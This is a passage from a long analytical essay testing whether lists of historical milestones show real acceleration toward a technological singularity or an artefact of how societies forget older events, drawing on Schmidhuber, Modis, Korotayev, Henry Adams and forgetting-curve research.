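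A more recent paper he co-wrote is hard to reconcile with this. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, because forecasts for such AI coincide with the convergence dates from evolutionary history. They expect a transition lasting 15 to 20 years that fundamentally changes how humanity evolves. Human-level AI by 2029 is compatible with a long-term slowdown afterwards. But in 2025 Korotayev also republished his argument that there is no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration of technology around the convergence date, and human-level AI is the usual reason for expecting one.

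The joint paper's inference is weak whichever reading is right. The lists fit a convergence date of 2010 or 2050 almost as well as 2029, and they don't show what kind of event should happen then. A match with someone's AI forecast therefore can't make it nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. It may well arrive by then, but the evidence for that has to come from AI research.

### If the lists were independent

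If Modis and Panov chose their events independently, their agreement would count against the simplest explanation of Schmidhuber's pattern, that one author kept adjusting his events until the ratio came out right. Two authors making arbitrary choices would have no reason to get the same exponent across eight or nine powers of ten, so something common to both would have to produce it.

The intervals could really be shrinking. For the human part of the series, Korotayev proposes that a larger population produces more inventors, whose inventions let the population grow faster. Fomin found that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between successive milestones on Panov's list, close to the factor of 2.67 by which the intervals shrink. If population and the milestones follow hyperbolas with the same convergence date, this match follows from the algebra and isn't separate support. The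 mechanism also can't explain the first four billion years, when there were no inventors, so the single trend from bacteria to the Internet would still need another explanation.

But the lists could also agree because their authors look back in the same way. Modis and Panov both worked at the start of the twenty-first century, with much more detailed records of recent centuries than of remote ones. Even if they had used entirely separate sources, they could still have shared a habit of dividing the recent past into years and the distant past into ages. Pooling independent lists averages out each author's quirks, but not a bias they all share. Adding more lists would therefore make the trend line smoother without showing whether the trend came from history or from how people remember it.

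## The case that memory produces the pattern

Schmidhuber raised the possibility of such a shared bias in 2006, noting that the people who compiled Kurzweil's lists were all contemporaries. He suspected that a general rule governs both individual memory and the collective memory in history books. Under his rule, adjacent stretches of the past get equal amounts of memory, although each is longer by a constant factor than the one after it.

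With a factor of two, the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets as much space as the period from four to eight. If a lifetime is 80 years, the 20,480 years between 256 and 512 lifetimes ago get the same space as the 80 years between one and two lifetimes ago. A year in the older period therefore gets 1/256 as much space as a year in the recent one, and Schmidhuber presumes that only a few "important" memories survive such compression.

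Under this rule, remembering a history twice as long takes only one more unit of memory, so about 34 units would reach from last year back to the Big Bang. The rule is therefore sensible for a memory of limited size, but only measurements of forgetting can show whether people's memories follow it.

Schmidhuber adds a variant that he calls similar, in which all events older than about n units of time get memory in proportion to 1/n. He compares it to his Speed Prior, a prediction rule under which all data that take more than about n steps to compute have a total probability of 1/n. If the variant works the same way, everything older than n years gets a total of 1/n units of memory. The stretch from n to 2n years ago then gets 1/n − 1/(2n), or 1/(2n), and the next doubling gets half of that, rather than an equal amount. The variant also doesn't fit his own list. For every milestone older than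 30,000 years, there should be about 10 older than 3,000 years and 100 older than 300, but his list has one, four and seven, respectively.

Each doubling of age gets an equal amount of memory only if the 1/n applies to each event separately, so that an event twice as old gets half as much memory.

### A historian in 1525

Schmidhuber illustrates the problem with an imaginary historian in 1525, who looks back on three recent breakthroughs: the start of Western printing in about 1444, the European arrival in America in 1492, and the Reformation in 1516. The second interval, 24 years, is half the first. If the intervals kept halving, the historian would have expected the next upheavals in 1528, 1534 and 1537, with the series converging in 1540.

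Schmidhuber says only that some historians of the time might have been inclined to reason this way. He also picked convenient dates. With the Gutenberg Bible of about 1455 and Luther's theses of 1517, the formula for three dates gives 1569. Still, people could have used major events to argue for convergence five centuries ago.

Schmidhuber's own list is more telling, because it puts printing, the ocean voyages and the Reformation in a single entry with the Mongol Empire, the Renaissance and Chinese guns. The historian of 1525 saw the first three as separate turning points, and the memory-allocation rule would predict that a list made nearly five centuries later would combine them.

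### Forgetting in proportion to age

A short calculation shows how forgetting could create the whole pattern. Suppose that major events happen at a constant true rate of r per year, and that people still recall an event of age a with probability k/a, where k is a constant. The expected number of recalled events between ages A and 2A is the integral of rk/a over that stretch:

rk × ln 2, or about 0.693rk.

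Each doubling of age, such as from 100 to 200 years ago or from 200 to 400, contributes the same number of remembered events. The older stretch contains twice as many events, but people recall each of them half as often.

With one major event a year, k must be 1/0.693 to keep an average of one per doubling. The recall chance is then 1/(0.693 × age), which is about 1 in 55 for an event 80 years old and 1 in 27,700 for one 40,000 years old. Of the 40,880 events between 80 and 40,960 years ago, people would recall about nine. (The formula can't hold for very recent events, because below an age of about 17 months it gives a probability above one.)

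The number of recalled events per year is a constant divided by how many years ago they happened. A constant ratio between successive intervals produces the same hyperbola, except that here the convergence date is the day someone compiles the list. The intervals shrink toward the present even though nothing in history has sped up. An exponent of one, the strongest part of Korotayev's result, therefore doesn't rule out a memory effect.

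The exponent limits what kind of forgetting could produce the pattern. If recall fell in inverse proportion to age to the power 0.9, each doubling of age would keep about 7 per cent more events than the more recent doubling next to it. Over the 30 doublings between four years and four billion years, the difference would grow to a factor of eight, and the exponent on a log-log plot would be 0.9. Korotayev's two exponents are within about 1 per cent of one, so recall would have to fall almost exactly in inverse proportion to age. The oldest milestones predate human memory, so for them the decline would have to come from how much evidence survives and how much attention people give it.

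Random recall would also produce a less regular pattern than the one in Panov's list. With an average of one recalled event per doubling, about 37 per cent of doublings would contain none and 26 per cent would contain two or more. The intervals would get shorter on average, but one would often be longer than the one before. At the average spacing of Panov's list, this should happen about 31 per cent of the time, or five or six times in 18 ratios, but it happens only once.

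Forgetting therefore produces neat halving only if each stretch of time also has a fixed quota of events. Textbook writers use something like a quota when they give one chapter to the twentieth century and one to the whole Stone Age, and Schmidhuber describes his milestones as the subjects of major chapters. The events must also fall at roughly the same point in each stretch. Events 300, 90 and 75 years old meet a quota of one per doubling (160 to 320 years, 80 to 160, and 40 to 80), but the intervals between them are 210 and 15 years. Schmidhuber avoided this problem by looking for an event near each date on a halving scale.

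A quota also removes information that random forgetting would preserve. If recall fell as 1/age and the true rate of events had risen tenfold in the past century, recent doublings of age would contain about ten times as many milestones as old ones. With a strict quota, they would contain the same number regardless of how the true rate had changed. A list compiled by quota therefore can't be evidence of real acceleration, though it is compatible with it.

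### A date that moves with the observer

The memory account can be tested by comparing lists of major events compiled in different centuries. If memory produces the pattern, the intervals in each list should converge on a date near the compiler's own time, whereas if history is converging on 2040, they should converge near 2040 in every list.

Kevin Kelly reaches a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium. He calls the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen. He first posted the essay 20 years ago and reposted it because people still think they are living through a singularity.

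Schmidhuber's list alone can't show whether the intervals are shrinking or memory makes it look so. The table compares his recent entries with the dates the same series would give if it converged in 2006, the year he compiled the list.

| Years before convergence | Date if convergence is in 2040 | Age in 2006 | Date if convergence is in 2006 | 10 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 760 | 1,246 | 726 | ±128 |
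| 640 | 1400 | 606 | 1366 | ±64 |
| 320 | 1720 | 286 | 1686 | ±32 |
| 160 | 1880 | 126 | 1846 | ±16 |
| 80 | 1960 | 46 | 1926 | ±8 |
| 40 | 2000 | 6 | 1966 | ±4 |

Corresponding dates in the two series are 34 years apart. For the older entries, that gap is well within the margin Schmidhuber allows, so only the four entries since 1700 can distinguish the two accounts. Those entries aren't evidence for 2040, because he measured them back from that date. The other series also matches important milestones. Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687, Morse opened his telegraph line in 1844, physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and people landed on the Moon in 1969. Each of these falls within the margin around a date in the fourth column.

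A small change to the forgetting rule would remove even this difference. People are often reluctant to call something a turning point while it is still new. If the chance of an event getting onto a list fell as 1/(age + 34) instead of 1/age, the list would converge 34 years after it was written, which for Schmidhuber's 2006 list is 2040. This kind of change can explain any single list that converges in the near future, so the test needs lists written in different periods.

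A list from 1909 would be much more informative. If Schmidhuber's series is right, that list would contain only one milestone after about 1720, the one near 1880. Under the pure memory rule, with the newest entry six years old as in his list, it would contain five, in about 1815, 1862, 1885, 1897 and 1903. The intervals would converge on 2040 in the first case and on 1909 in the second.

The modern lists were compiled too close together to show whether the convergence date shifts with the date of the list. Panov's convergence date, 2004, fits the memory account well, since he presented his list in November 2003. But Korotayev used a different method on the same milestones and got 2027. That 23-year difference is as large as the shift the memory account would predict between lists compiled a generation apart.

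### Henry Adams's phases

The American historian Henry Adams proposed that human thought passes through phases, much as ice turns into water and then steam. He made this argument in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919).

Adams started with his Mechanical Phase, which he dated from 1600, around the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, to 1900. He assumed that the average motion of thought in each phase was the square of the motion in the phase before. He took this to mean that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous phase's.

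| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 (300²) | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

The last phase, he wrote, would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He was less sure what would follow. If humanity gained control of cosmic forces, the consequences might be as surprising as water turning to vapour. But thought might also stop advancing for a very long time.

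The arithmetic is roughly right, since the square root of 300 is 17.3 and the square root of that is 4.2. But his series isn't a geometric progression like Schmidhuber's. The second phase is 1/300 as long as the first, the third is about 1/17 as long as the second, and the fourth is about a quarter as long as the third. Repeated square roots of a number above one approach one but never fall below it, so if he had continued the series, the phases would have levelled off at about a year each.

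A worse problem is that the rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time, which no law of history could do. The Mechanical Phase lasts 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905. The Ethereal Phase would have ended less than eight months later, before Adams wrote the essay. If the calculation is done in decades, the two phases end in about 1955 and 1978.

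Adams also considered a later date. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, to 2000, the next two phases would last 20 and 4.5 years, and the series would end in about 2025. That is close to modern forecasts, but Adams had no evidence that the phase would end in 2000. He was arguing that the last phase would be about the same length even if a physicist wanted another fifty or a hundred years of experience before closing the Mechanical Phase. Extending it by fifty years would end the series in about 1973. In each case, the final date is the assumed end of the Mechanical Phase plus 21 to 25 years.

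Adams's main date of 1921, 12 years after the essay, therefore fits the memory account better than a fixed convergence in the 2020s or 2040s. The date is still weak evidence, because Adams didn't count remembered events. He inferred acceleration from physical quantities such as coal output and horsepower, and thought that by any such measure society had a thousand times as much force in 1900 as in 1800. That figure is far too high for most measures of output, but the growth he had in mind was real and not an effect of forgetting.

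Memory may have had more influence on where he drew the boundaries. He considered placing one at about the year 500, when monotheism was replacing polytheism, but decided that the change had concentrated religious thought without redirecting it. So a single phase covers everything from the origin of human thought to Galileo. He was more willing to see a change of direction in his own lifetime, and suggested that a generation trained after 1900 might regard the shift to electromagnetism and radium as the sharpest the human mind had ever made.

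Later authors have only partly agreed with Adams. Modis places a milestone near 1900, but Panov has none between 1835 and 1950. Adams named his final phase after the ether, but Einstein had published a theory that made the ether unnecessary in 1905, and most physicists had abandoned it within a few decades.

One forecast from 1909 is not enough evidence to decide between the accounts. A proper test would apply the same formula to many lists of major events from, say, 1800, 1850 and 1900, written by people with no interest in convergence.

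### Modis's reply to himself

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used in the countdown graph, has argued both sides. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he attacked Kurzweil's forecast mainly with evidence that growth slows down, but he also raised the possibility that there had been no large-scale acceleration. He says he got this passage into the book despite the "vehement objections" of its editor.

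After someone told Modis that he should have listed Facebook as a milestone because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was. He reasoned that people are more aware of recent events, and that fewer stand out the further back they look. He thought this would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones. If so, the apparent approach to a singularity would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

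This is essentially Schmidhuber's idea, without a formula for how quickly events fade. Modis also saw a strong hint of an illusion in von Neumann's remark that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. That reading is doubtful, since the wording is Ulam's and could just as well describe something real.

Thirteen years later, Modis (2025) reprinted the passage and answered it in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He now bases his forecasts on 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He concedes some truth in what he wrote about forgetting, but he expects people to remember the few most important milestones. He adds that his forecasts depend heavily on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. He also thinks it unlikely that a great recent milestone has gone unnoticed,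 since people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once.

He is surely right that nobody has forgotten the printing press or the steam engine, but the memory account can still be true. It requires only that the older an event is, the more important it must be to get its own place on the list. A window of under six centuries is long enough for this to matter, because its oldest milestone is about 19 times as old as the Internet. Under the 1/age rule, that milestone's chance of being listed would be about one-nineteenth of the Internet's.

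As a check, the table below uses Modis's own dates to compare the ages in 2025 of his six most recent milestones with a series in which each age is half the one before.

| Milestone | Age in 2025 | Age halved each time |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 567 | 567 |
| Industrial Revolution | 256 | 284 |
| Modern physics | 129 | 142 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 74 | 71 |
| Internet, human genome | 30 | 35 |
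| Artificial intelligence | 2 | 18 |

Four of the five milestones after the Renaissance are within about 15 per cent of the ages that the memory rule predicts. So the period that Modis uses to rule out a memory effect shows the pattern that such an effect would produce. AI is the exception, because the rule predicts a milestone in about 2007 instead, when the first iPhone came out and Facebook was spreading rapidly.

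These dates don't prove the memory account, because a real convergence in 2040 fits them about as well. Measured from 2040, all six are within 25 per cent of a halving series, and AI is within 7 per cent. The comparison depends mostly on whether AI ranks with the Industrial Revolution, which Modis had to judge two years after the date he gives for AI. He has also moved somewhat closer to the person who suggested Facebook, since the last entry on his 2025 list reads "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

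His method of building the list adds to the problem. He collected 128 milestones from several sources, including Sagan, Boyer and ChatGPT, sorted them into time bins that get geometrically longer toward the past, and took the peak of each cluster as one milestone. This comes close to applying the memory-allocation rule on purpose, because events a century apart can easily share a cluster if they are old but fall into different clusters if they are recent. The printing press, Columbus's voyage and Kepler's astronomy, which span about a century and a half, share one milestone, while the 72 years from 1951 to 2023 contain three.

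Modis tried to check the result with a second set of "major" milestones, which gave nearly the same forecasts. But he defined a major milestone as one that appears at least twice in his data, so he was measuring importance by how often present-day sources mention an event. This can't show that important events stay remembered, because an event that had faded from those sources would count as unimportant.

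His reply also covers only the last six milestones. He defends his forecasts by pointing out that the earlier milestones barely affect them, so his 2012 explanation could still account for the crowding from fire to the Renaissance.

The memory account predicts that these recent entries should merge as they age. In 2100, the transistor, the Internet and the AI of 2023 will be 149, 105 and 77 years old, so the oldest will be less than twice as old as the youngest. If Schmidhuber's rule is right, people compiling lists then will give all three one entry, much as he did with printing, the voyages and the Reformation.

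## Modis's case that the acceleration has peaked

Modis accepts that the intervals between major milestones have shrunk, but he expects them to start lengthening soon. He thinks the pace of change follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks within the lifetime of people now alive. Korotayev also expects a slowdown, but Modis has been forecasting the dates of individual milestones since 2002.

Modis explains the shape with a cup of coffee, an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. The cup is easy to describe before stirring, when the cream sits on top, and again once the cream has mixed in completely. Complexity is highest in between, when the cream forms swirls. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, rises throughout, and fastest around the middle. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in a journal in 2022, Modis (2024) therefore treats complexity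 as the rate at which entropy grows, so complexity follows a bell-shaped curve if entropy follows an S-shaped one.

The analogy is weaker for societies than for coffee because a cup left alone is close to a closed system, whereas societies draw energy from outside. Modis acknowledges this, and also that the link between entropy and complexity doesn't hold rigorously in every case. Even if the analogy is sound, he needs the milestones to work out when the peak comes.

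### From intervals to a bell

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone counts for more if it changes a lot, or if the world then stays as it is for a long time. He keeps only milestones of the highest importance and treats them all as equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔT is the interval to the next milestone, the added complexity is

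ΔC = I / ΔT.

The units are arbitrary, so the importance, I, of each milestone can be set to one. Modern physics came 55 years before the milestone that groups nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, so the complexity added by modern physics is 1/55, or about 0.018.

Modis then fits the values with the slope of a logistic curve, an S-curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

ΔC(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))].

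Here x is the milestone's place in the list, x₀ is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the total complexity that will ever accumulate. Early in the curve, the ratio of each interval to the one before is constant at e^(−α). With α at about 0.79, as in his recent fit, each early interval is 45 per cent as long as the one before. The ratio rises toward one near the peak, and well past the peak each interval is 2.2 times as long as the one before.

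Modis uses each milestone's place in the list instead of its calendar date because recent milestones are too close together to fit a logistic curve in ordinary time. The "exponential" fit he compares with the logistic is therefore Schmidhuber's pattern, in which each interval is a constant fraction of the one before. In the 2002 study, that fraction is 0.47 and the series converges in about 2020.

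### Twenty-eight milestones, then fourteen

For the 2002 study, Modis pooled 302 dates from 13 lists and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. The bell curve fitted better than the constant ratio, with a "confidence level" of 70 per cent against 30 per cent. These figures are the chances that a correct curve would miss the data by at least as much, so 30 per cent isn't low enough to rule the constant ratio out. The two curves differ noticeably only at the most recent data point. Modis had no spread between sources from which to estimate an error for that point, so he used the average error.

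Modis also argued from common sense that if the intervals kept shrinking by a constant ratio, all future change would have to happen within about 25 years. That means the pattern has to break, but the intervals could keep shrinking more and more slowly instead of getting longer.

In his 2025 paper, Modis dropped everything before the use of fire and added newer sources. Besides the lists from Sagan and Boyer, he used one he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates, a CERN physicist and a chemical engineer each suggested one or two additions, and he counts them as having tacitly approved the rest.

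| | 2002 study | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 302 | 128 |
| Milestones | 28, Big Bang to Internet | 14, fire to AI |
| Position of the peak | 27.89 | 13.75 |
| Date of the peak | about 1990 | about 2016 |
| Shortest interval on the curve | 38 years | 26 years |
| Next milestones | 2038, 2083, 2152 | 2050–2052, 2085–2092, 2142–2163 |

The ranges in the last row come from two fits, one to all the entries and one to those that appear at least twice. The ranges are less precise than they look, since the parameters Modis prints for the first fit give 2049 and 2082, but his table of forecasts lists 2052 and 2092.

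In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats the second fit and the forecast for about 2050, but is more cautious. He now describes the milestones as a "heuristic indicator" and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### A milestone ten years early

The first milestone date that Modis forecast in 2002 was 2038, five years too late by his own method. His curve put the milestone 38 years after the Internet milestone of 1995, but he counted from 2000. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2020), an update under the same title, corrects the date to 2033 and suggests that the milestone could combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis also pointed out that, under the constant ratio, milestones should have occurred in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. By the 2022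 paper, the number of missed milestones had risen to five.

In November 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Modis's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023) counted AI as the latest milestone. AI came 28 years after the Internet. The bell curve gives an interval of 38 years and the constant-ratio curve gives 13, so the bell curve was closer.

Modis concluded from the 2002 curve that change was fastest around 1990 and would slow from then on. But the interval then fell from 45 years to 28, well below the curve's minimum of 37.6 years, which it reaches at its peak. By his own measure, the rate of change rose by more than half.

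AI's early arrival also raised the added complexity of the previous milestone, the Internet, from a predicted 0.0265 to 0.0357, although nothing about the Internet had changed. The peak moved later by 26 years, to about 2016, three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. Modis describes his 2002 conclusion as reinforced, but only his claim that the peak is about now survived the change in date.

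Which forecast did better also depends on the date given to AI. Modis dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects, which is defensible for AI. If he had used the deep-learning breakthroughs of about 2012, the interval would have been 17 years, and the constant-ratio forecast would have been much closer than the bell curve's. He has also split up the cluster he expected for 2033, making AI a separate milestone and moving nanotechnology and bioengineering to the one due around 2050.

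### Where the peak comes from

The table below gives the dates Modis used for his fit to all the entries. The last column shows each milestone's age in 2000 divided by the age of the next.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Interval to the next (years) | Age ÷ next age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 700,000 | 433,333 | 2.6 |
| *Homo sapiens*, speech | 266,667 | 166,667 | 2.7 |
| Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 53,750 | 2.2 |
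| Rock art | 46,250 | 36,179 | 4.6 |
| Agriculture, cities | 10,071 | 5,422 | 2.2 |
| Wheel, writing | 4,649 | 2,171 | 1.9 |
| Classical thought | 2,478 | 1,140 | 1.9 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,338 | 796 | 2.5 |
| Renaissance, printing | 542 | 311 | 2.3 |
| Industrial Revolution | 231 | 127 | 2.2 |
| Modern physics | 104 | 55 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 49 | 44 | 9.8 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | 28 | |
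| Artificial intelligence | −23 | not yet known | |

Every interval is shorter than the one before it, so the data contain no decline, and the fitted peak lies beyond the last measured value. AI is the only milestone past the peak, and it can't have a value until the next milestone arrives. By Modis's definition, AI will have added more complexity than the Internet if that milestone comes before 2051, and less if it comes later. In the 2023 version he expected AI to add somewhat less than the Internet, and in 2025 slightly more. The two fits in the 2025 paper give AI values of 0.0350 and 0.0363, one below and one above the Internet's 0.0357.

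Modis's complexity values come from inverting the intervals, so they add no new information. The Internet scores about 15,000 times as high as the use of fire only because the next milestone followed it about 15,000 times as soon. Nobody measured how complex society was before or after either of them. Someone who doubts that the intervals reflect history therefore has no reason to trust the complexity values.

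Choosing a bell curve guarantees a peak somewhere. Well before that peak, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, and a taller bell with a later peak fits the early stretch equally well. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* similarly notes that the 2002 data could be the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity. Sandberg (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that S-curves tend to forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

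Modis reports an R² of 0.985 for the bell curve, but a constant interval ratio of about 0.61, fitted by least squares, matches the same 13 values almost as well (R² = 0.98) with one fewer parameter. The constant ratio puts the next milestone in about 2040 instead of 2050.

The best evidence for a change of trend is that the last two ratios, 0.80 and 0.64, are higher than most of the earlier ones. The intervals are still shrinking, but less steeply. An event rate that grew exponentially over calendar time would produce the same pattern without ever reaching a peak, and Modis doesn't test this possibility. If the event rate has doubled every 82 years since the Industrial Revolution, which he dates to 1769, the later milestones should fall in 1895, 1954, 1994 and 2023. His dates are 1896, 1951, 1995 and 2023. Five dates are too few to establish a law, especially when the starting date, the last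 date and the doubling time are all chosen to fit, but they show that a weaker acceleration needn't mean a peak. This curve puts the next milestone around 2046.

The intervals have also levelled off before without reaching a peak. In the 28-milestone list, the interval after Greek democracy and the Buddha is 997 years and the next is 901, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio that suggested a peak in 1990 was also 0.90, from 50 years to 45. But the interval after the 901 years was only 316. Modis knows about these pauses, and in 2002 he drew seven smaller S-curves within the long rise. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) accepts that a new S-curve can take over from an old one after a lull. He expects the next step to go down because that would fit the large curve, but the recent flattening is supposed to establish that curve in the first place.

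The peak also falls suspiciously close to the end of each list. The 2002 list ends in 1995 and peaks around 1990, and the 2025 list ends in 2023 and peaks around 2016. In 2002 Modis also fitted 13 "critical transitions" compiled by Richard Coren, which end with digital computing in 1945, and got a peak around 1860. He took this as some corroboration of the 1990 peak, although he called the close match fortuitous. In all three cases the peak falls between a tenth and a quarter of a step before the final milestone, so its date may depend mostly on where the list ends.

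Modis offers population growth as separate support. In his fit, the annual increase in world population peaks in 1997, about 25 years before complexity does. That gap is roughly the time a newborn takes to start contributing to society, though he doesn't claim this proves a causal link. The comparison also places AI at the top of the complexity curve, using a complexity value for AI that the curve itself predicted.

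### How much of the spacing the bins create

In 2002 Modis sorted the dates into time bins that get longer toward the past. He chose the widths so that each bin would contain one cluster of entries and yield one milestone. He says the choice wasn't arbitrary, because it became obvious when he plotted the dates on linear graphs with bins of various sizes.

Such bins can make events seem to accelerate when their rate is constant. Suppose that one notable event happens every year, and that the bins cover ages of 50 to 100 years, 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 800. The events in these bins have average ages of 75, 150, 300 and 600 years, so the intervals between the resulting milestones shrink from 300 years to 150 to 75 toward the present. By Modis's formula, added complexity then doubles at every step.

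Modis's dates from agriculture to nuclear energy look much like what widening bins would produce. Each milestone is between 1.9 and 2.5 times as old as the next, with an average factor of 2.14. If events were spread evenly through history, sorting them into bins that widen by that factor going back in time would make the intervals shrink about 96-fold over the same period. His intervals shrink 99-fold, from 5,422 years to 55. A history that really accelerated could produce the same spacing, so dates obtained this way can't show whether history was even or accelerating. One check would be to repeat the sorting with much narrower bins and see whether the same clusters appear.

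Modis noticed a similar distortion in one of his sources, Sagan's calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. He complained that Sagan listed events "as if he is driven by the structure of the time buckets". The bins don't fully explain Modis's own list, however. The factor of 4.6 between rock art and agriculture is about what one empty bin would leave, so the method didn't force a milestone into every bin.

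The bins also don't explain the most recent intervals, which determine the peak. Those intervals depend on a few dates that Modis largely chose himself. In the 2002 study, the milestones at 1950 and 1995 came only from his own list, and the 45-year interval between them distinguished the bell curve from a constant ratio. A constant ratio would have put the next milestone 29 years after 1950, in about 1979. Kurzweil's countdown graph has a milestone at about that time, the personal computer.

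## How people and societies remember events as they age

The memory explanation works only if recall of equally important events falls in proportion to 1/age, which psychologists can measure. To explain the milestone lists, this relationship would have to hold for events from a few years to billions of years old. But experiments on individuals cover delays from minutes to decades, and studies of what whole societies remember cover little more than a century.

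### Forgetting in one person's memory

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first forgetting curve in 1885, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less work he needed to learn them again. Relearning took 58 per cent less work after about 20 minutes and 21 per cent less after 31 days. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Their one subject spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and the results were similar.

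If memory faded exponentially, it would lose the same fraction every hour. Ebbinghaus measured his memory by how much less time he needed to relearn material, and these savings fell by about a quarter between the tests at 20 minutes and one hour. At that rate almost nothing would have remained the next day, but he still saved a third of the original learning time. Under a power law, memory loses the same fraction each time the delay doubles, so it fades quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

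The 1/age rule is also a power law, with an exponent of one, but Ebbinghaus forgot much more slowly than it predicts. A power law through his first and last results has an exponent of about 0.13, so each tenfold increase in the delay removes about a quarter of the savings. Between 20 minutes and 31 days, his savings shrank less than threefold, while the 1/age rule predicts a decline of more than 2,000-fold.

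Forgetting at the rate Ebbinghaus measured couldn't produce the shrinking intervals seen in lists of historical milestones. If major events happened at a steady rate, the gaps between remembered events would be less than twice as long 10,000 years ago as 100 years ago. They would be 100 times as long if the chance of remembering an event were inversely proportional to its age.

Other experiments support the power law but don't show that it is the only function that fits. *On the Form of Forgetting* describes tests of word recall and face recognition in people, and of pigeons that had to match a sample after a delay. A power function fitted all the results better than five alternatives, including an exponential and a hyperbolic function. But according to Ridgeway, Mozer and Bowles (2017), when Rubin and Wenzel tried 105 functions on each of 210 published data sets in 1996, four did about equally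 well. One was a power function, and all four used a roughly logarithmic scale of time.

Power laws may fit so often because the data mix memories that fade at different speeds. The fast-fading ones disappear first, so the average is increasingly made up of durable ones and falls more slowly. This could even produce 1/age exactly. Suppose that each event fades exponentially, and that the yearly forgetting rates λ range evenly from zero to a maximum m. The share of events that people still remember after t years is then

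(1/m) ∫₀ᵐ e^(−λt) dλ = (1 − e^(−mt)) / (mt),

which is very close to 1/(mt) once t is several times 1/m. With a maximum rate of 10 per cent a year, a tenth of events survive for 100 years, a twentieth for 200 years and a hundredth for 1,000 years. A society could therefore follow Schmidhuber's rule without allocating memory to stretches of the past at all. However, the exponent comes out at one only if the rates range evenly all the way down to zero. If very durable events are rarer than that, memory falls more steeply, and if they are more common, it falls less steeply. The memory account gives no reason to expect the even case.

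Adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three or four, a lot from the past few years, and more from between the ages of about 10 and 30 than they would if memory faded smoothly with time. Psychologists call this last effect the reminiscence bump, and it also appears when people name important public events. For Schmidhuber, born in 1963, the bump would run from about 1973 to 1993 and include his milestone of 1990. This overlap is only suggestive, and a 20-year bump can affect at most the last entry or two on a list that covers millennia.

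### What people name from world history

Individuals forget much too slowly to explain why the intervals between major events appear to shrink, but societies might forget differently. The most direct way to find out is to ask people for the most important events in history and count how many come from each period. However, each count reflects the number of important events in that period multiplied by the chance that people recall them, so the survey alone can't separate the two.

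If the true rate of events rises toward the present as 1/(years ago)ᵇ, and recall falls as 1/ageᶠ, then the answers fall as

1/age^(b + f).

The exponent for the real increase in the frequency of events, b, and the exponent for forgetting, f, add together. The exponent of one that Korotayev found in milestone lists could therefore mean that b is zero and f is one, as the memory account holds, that b is one and f is zero, or that each is a half. A survey at a single date can't separate the two, but it does set an upper limit on forgetting, because f can't exceed their sum unless important events used to be more frequent than they are now.

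James Pennebaker, Darío Páez and Jean-Claude Deschamps (2006) asked students in Europe, the United States and Japan to name the most important events of the last 10, 100 and 1,000 years. According to *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017), 60 per cent of the events the students named for the last 1,000 years came from the most recent 300 years.

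For *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009), Liu, Paez and colleagues asked nearly 1,600 university students in 12 countries, including China, Brazil and East Timor, to imagine teaching a seminar on world history and to list the seven most important events. The students, surveyed between 2003 and 2006, could choose events from any period. On average, 72 per cent of the events they listed were from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and another 7 per cent were from the nineteenth.

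Samoilenko and colleagues measured how much Wikipedia covers different periods, instead of asking people. They collected the English article on the history of each of the 193 UN member states, its counterparts in other European languages, and every article these pages linked to. They extracted about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016 from 30 language editions. Depending on the edition, 60 to 80 per cent of the mentions were of years since 1800.

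The table compares these results with equal coverage of every year and with the 1/age rule. The rule gives infinite weight to the present moment, so its figures start with events one year old.

| What people named or wrote about | Recent part | Equal coverage | 1/age | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
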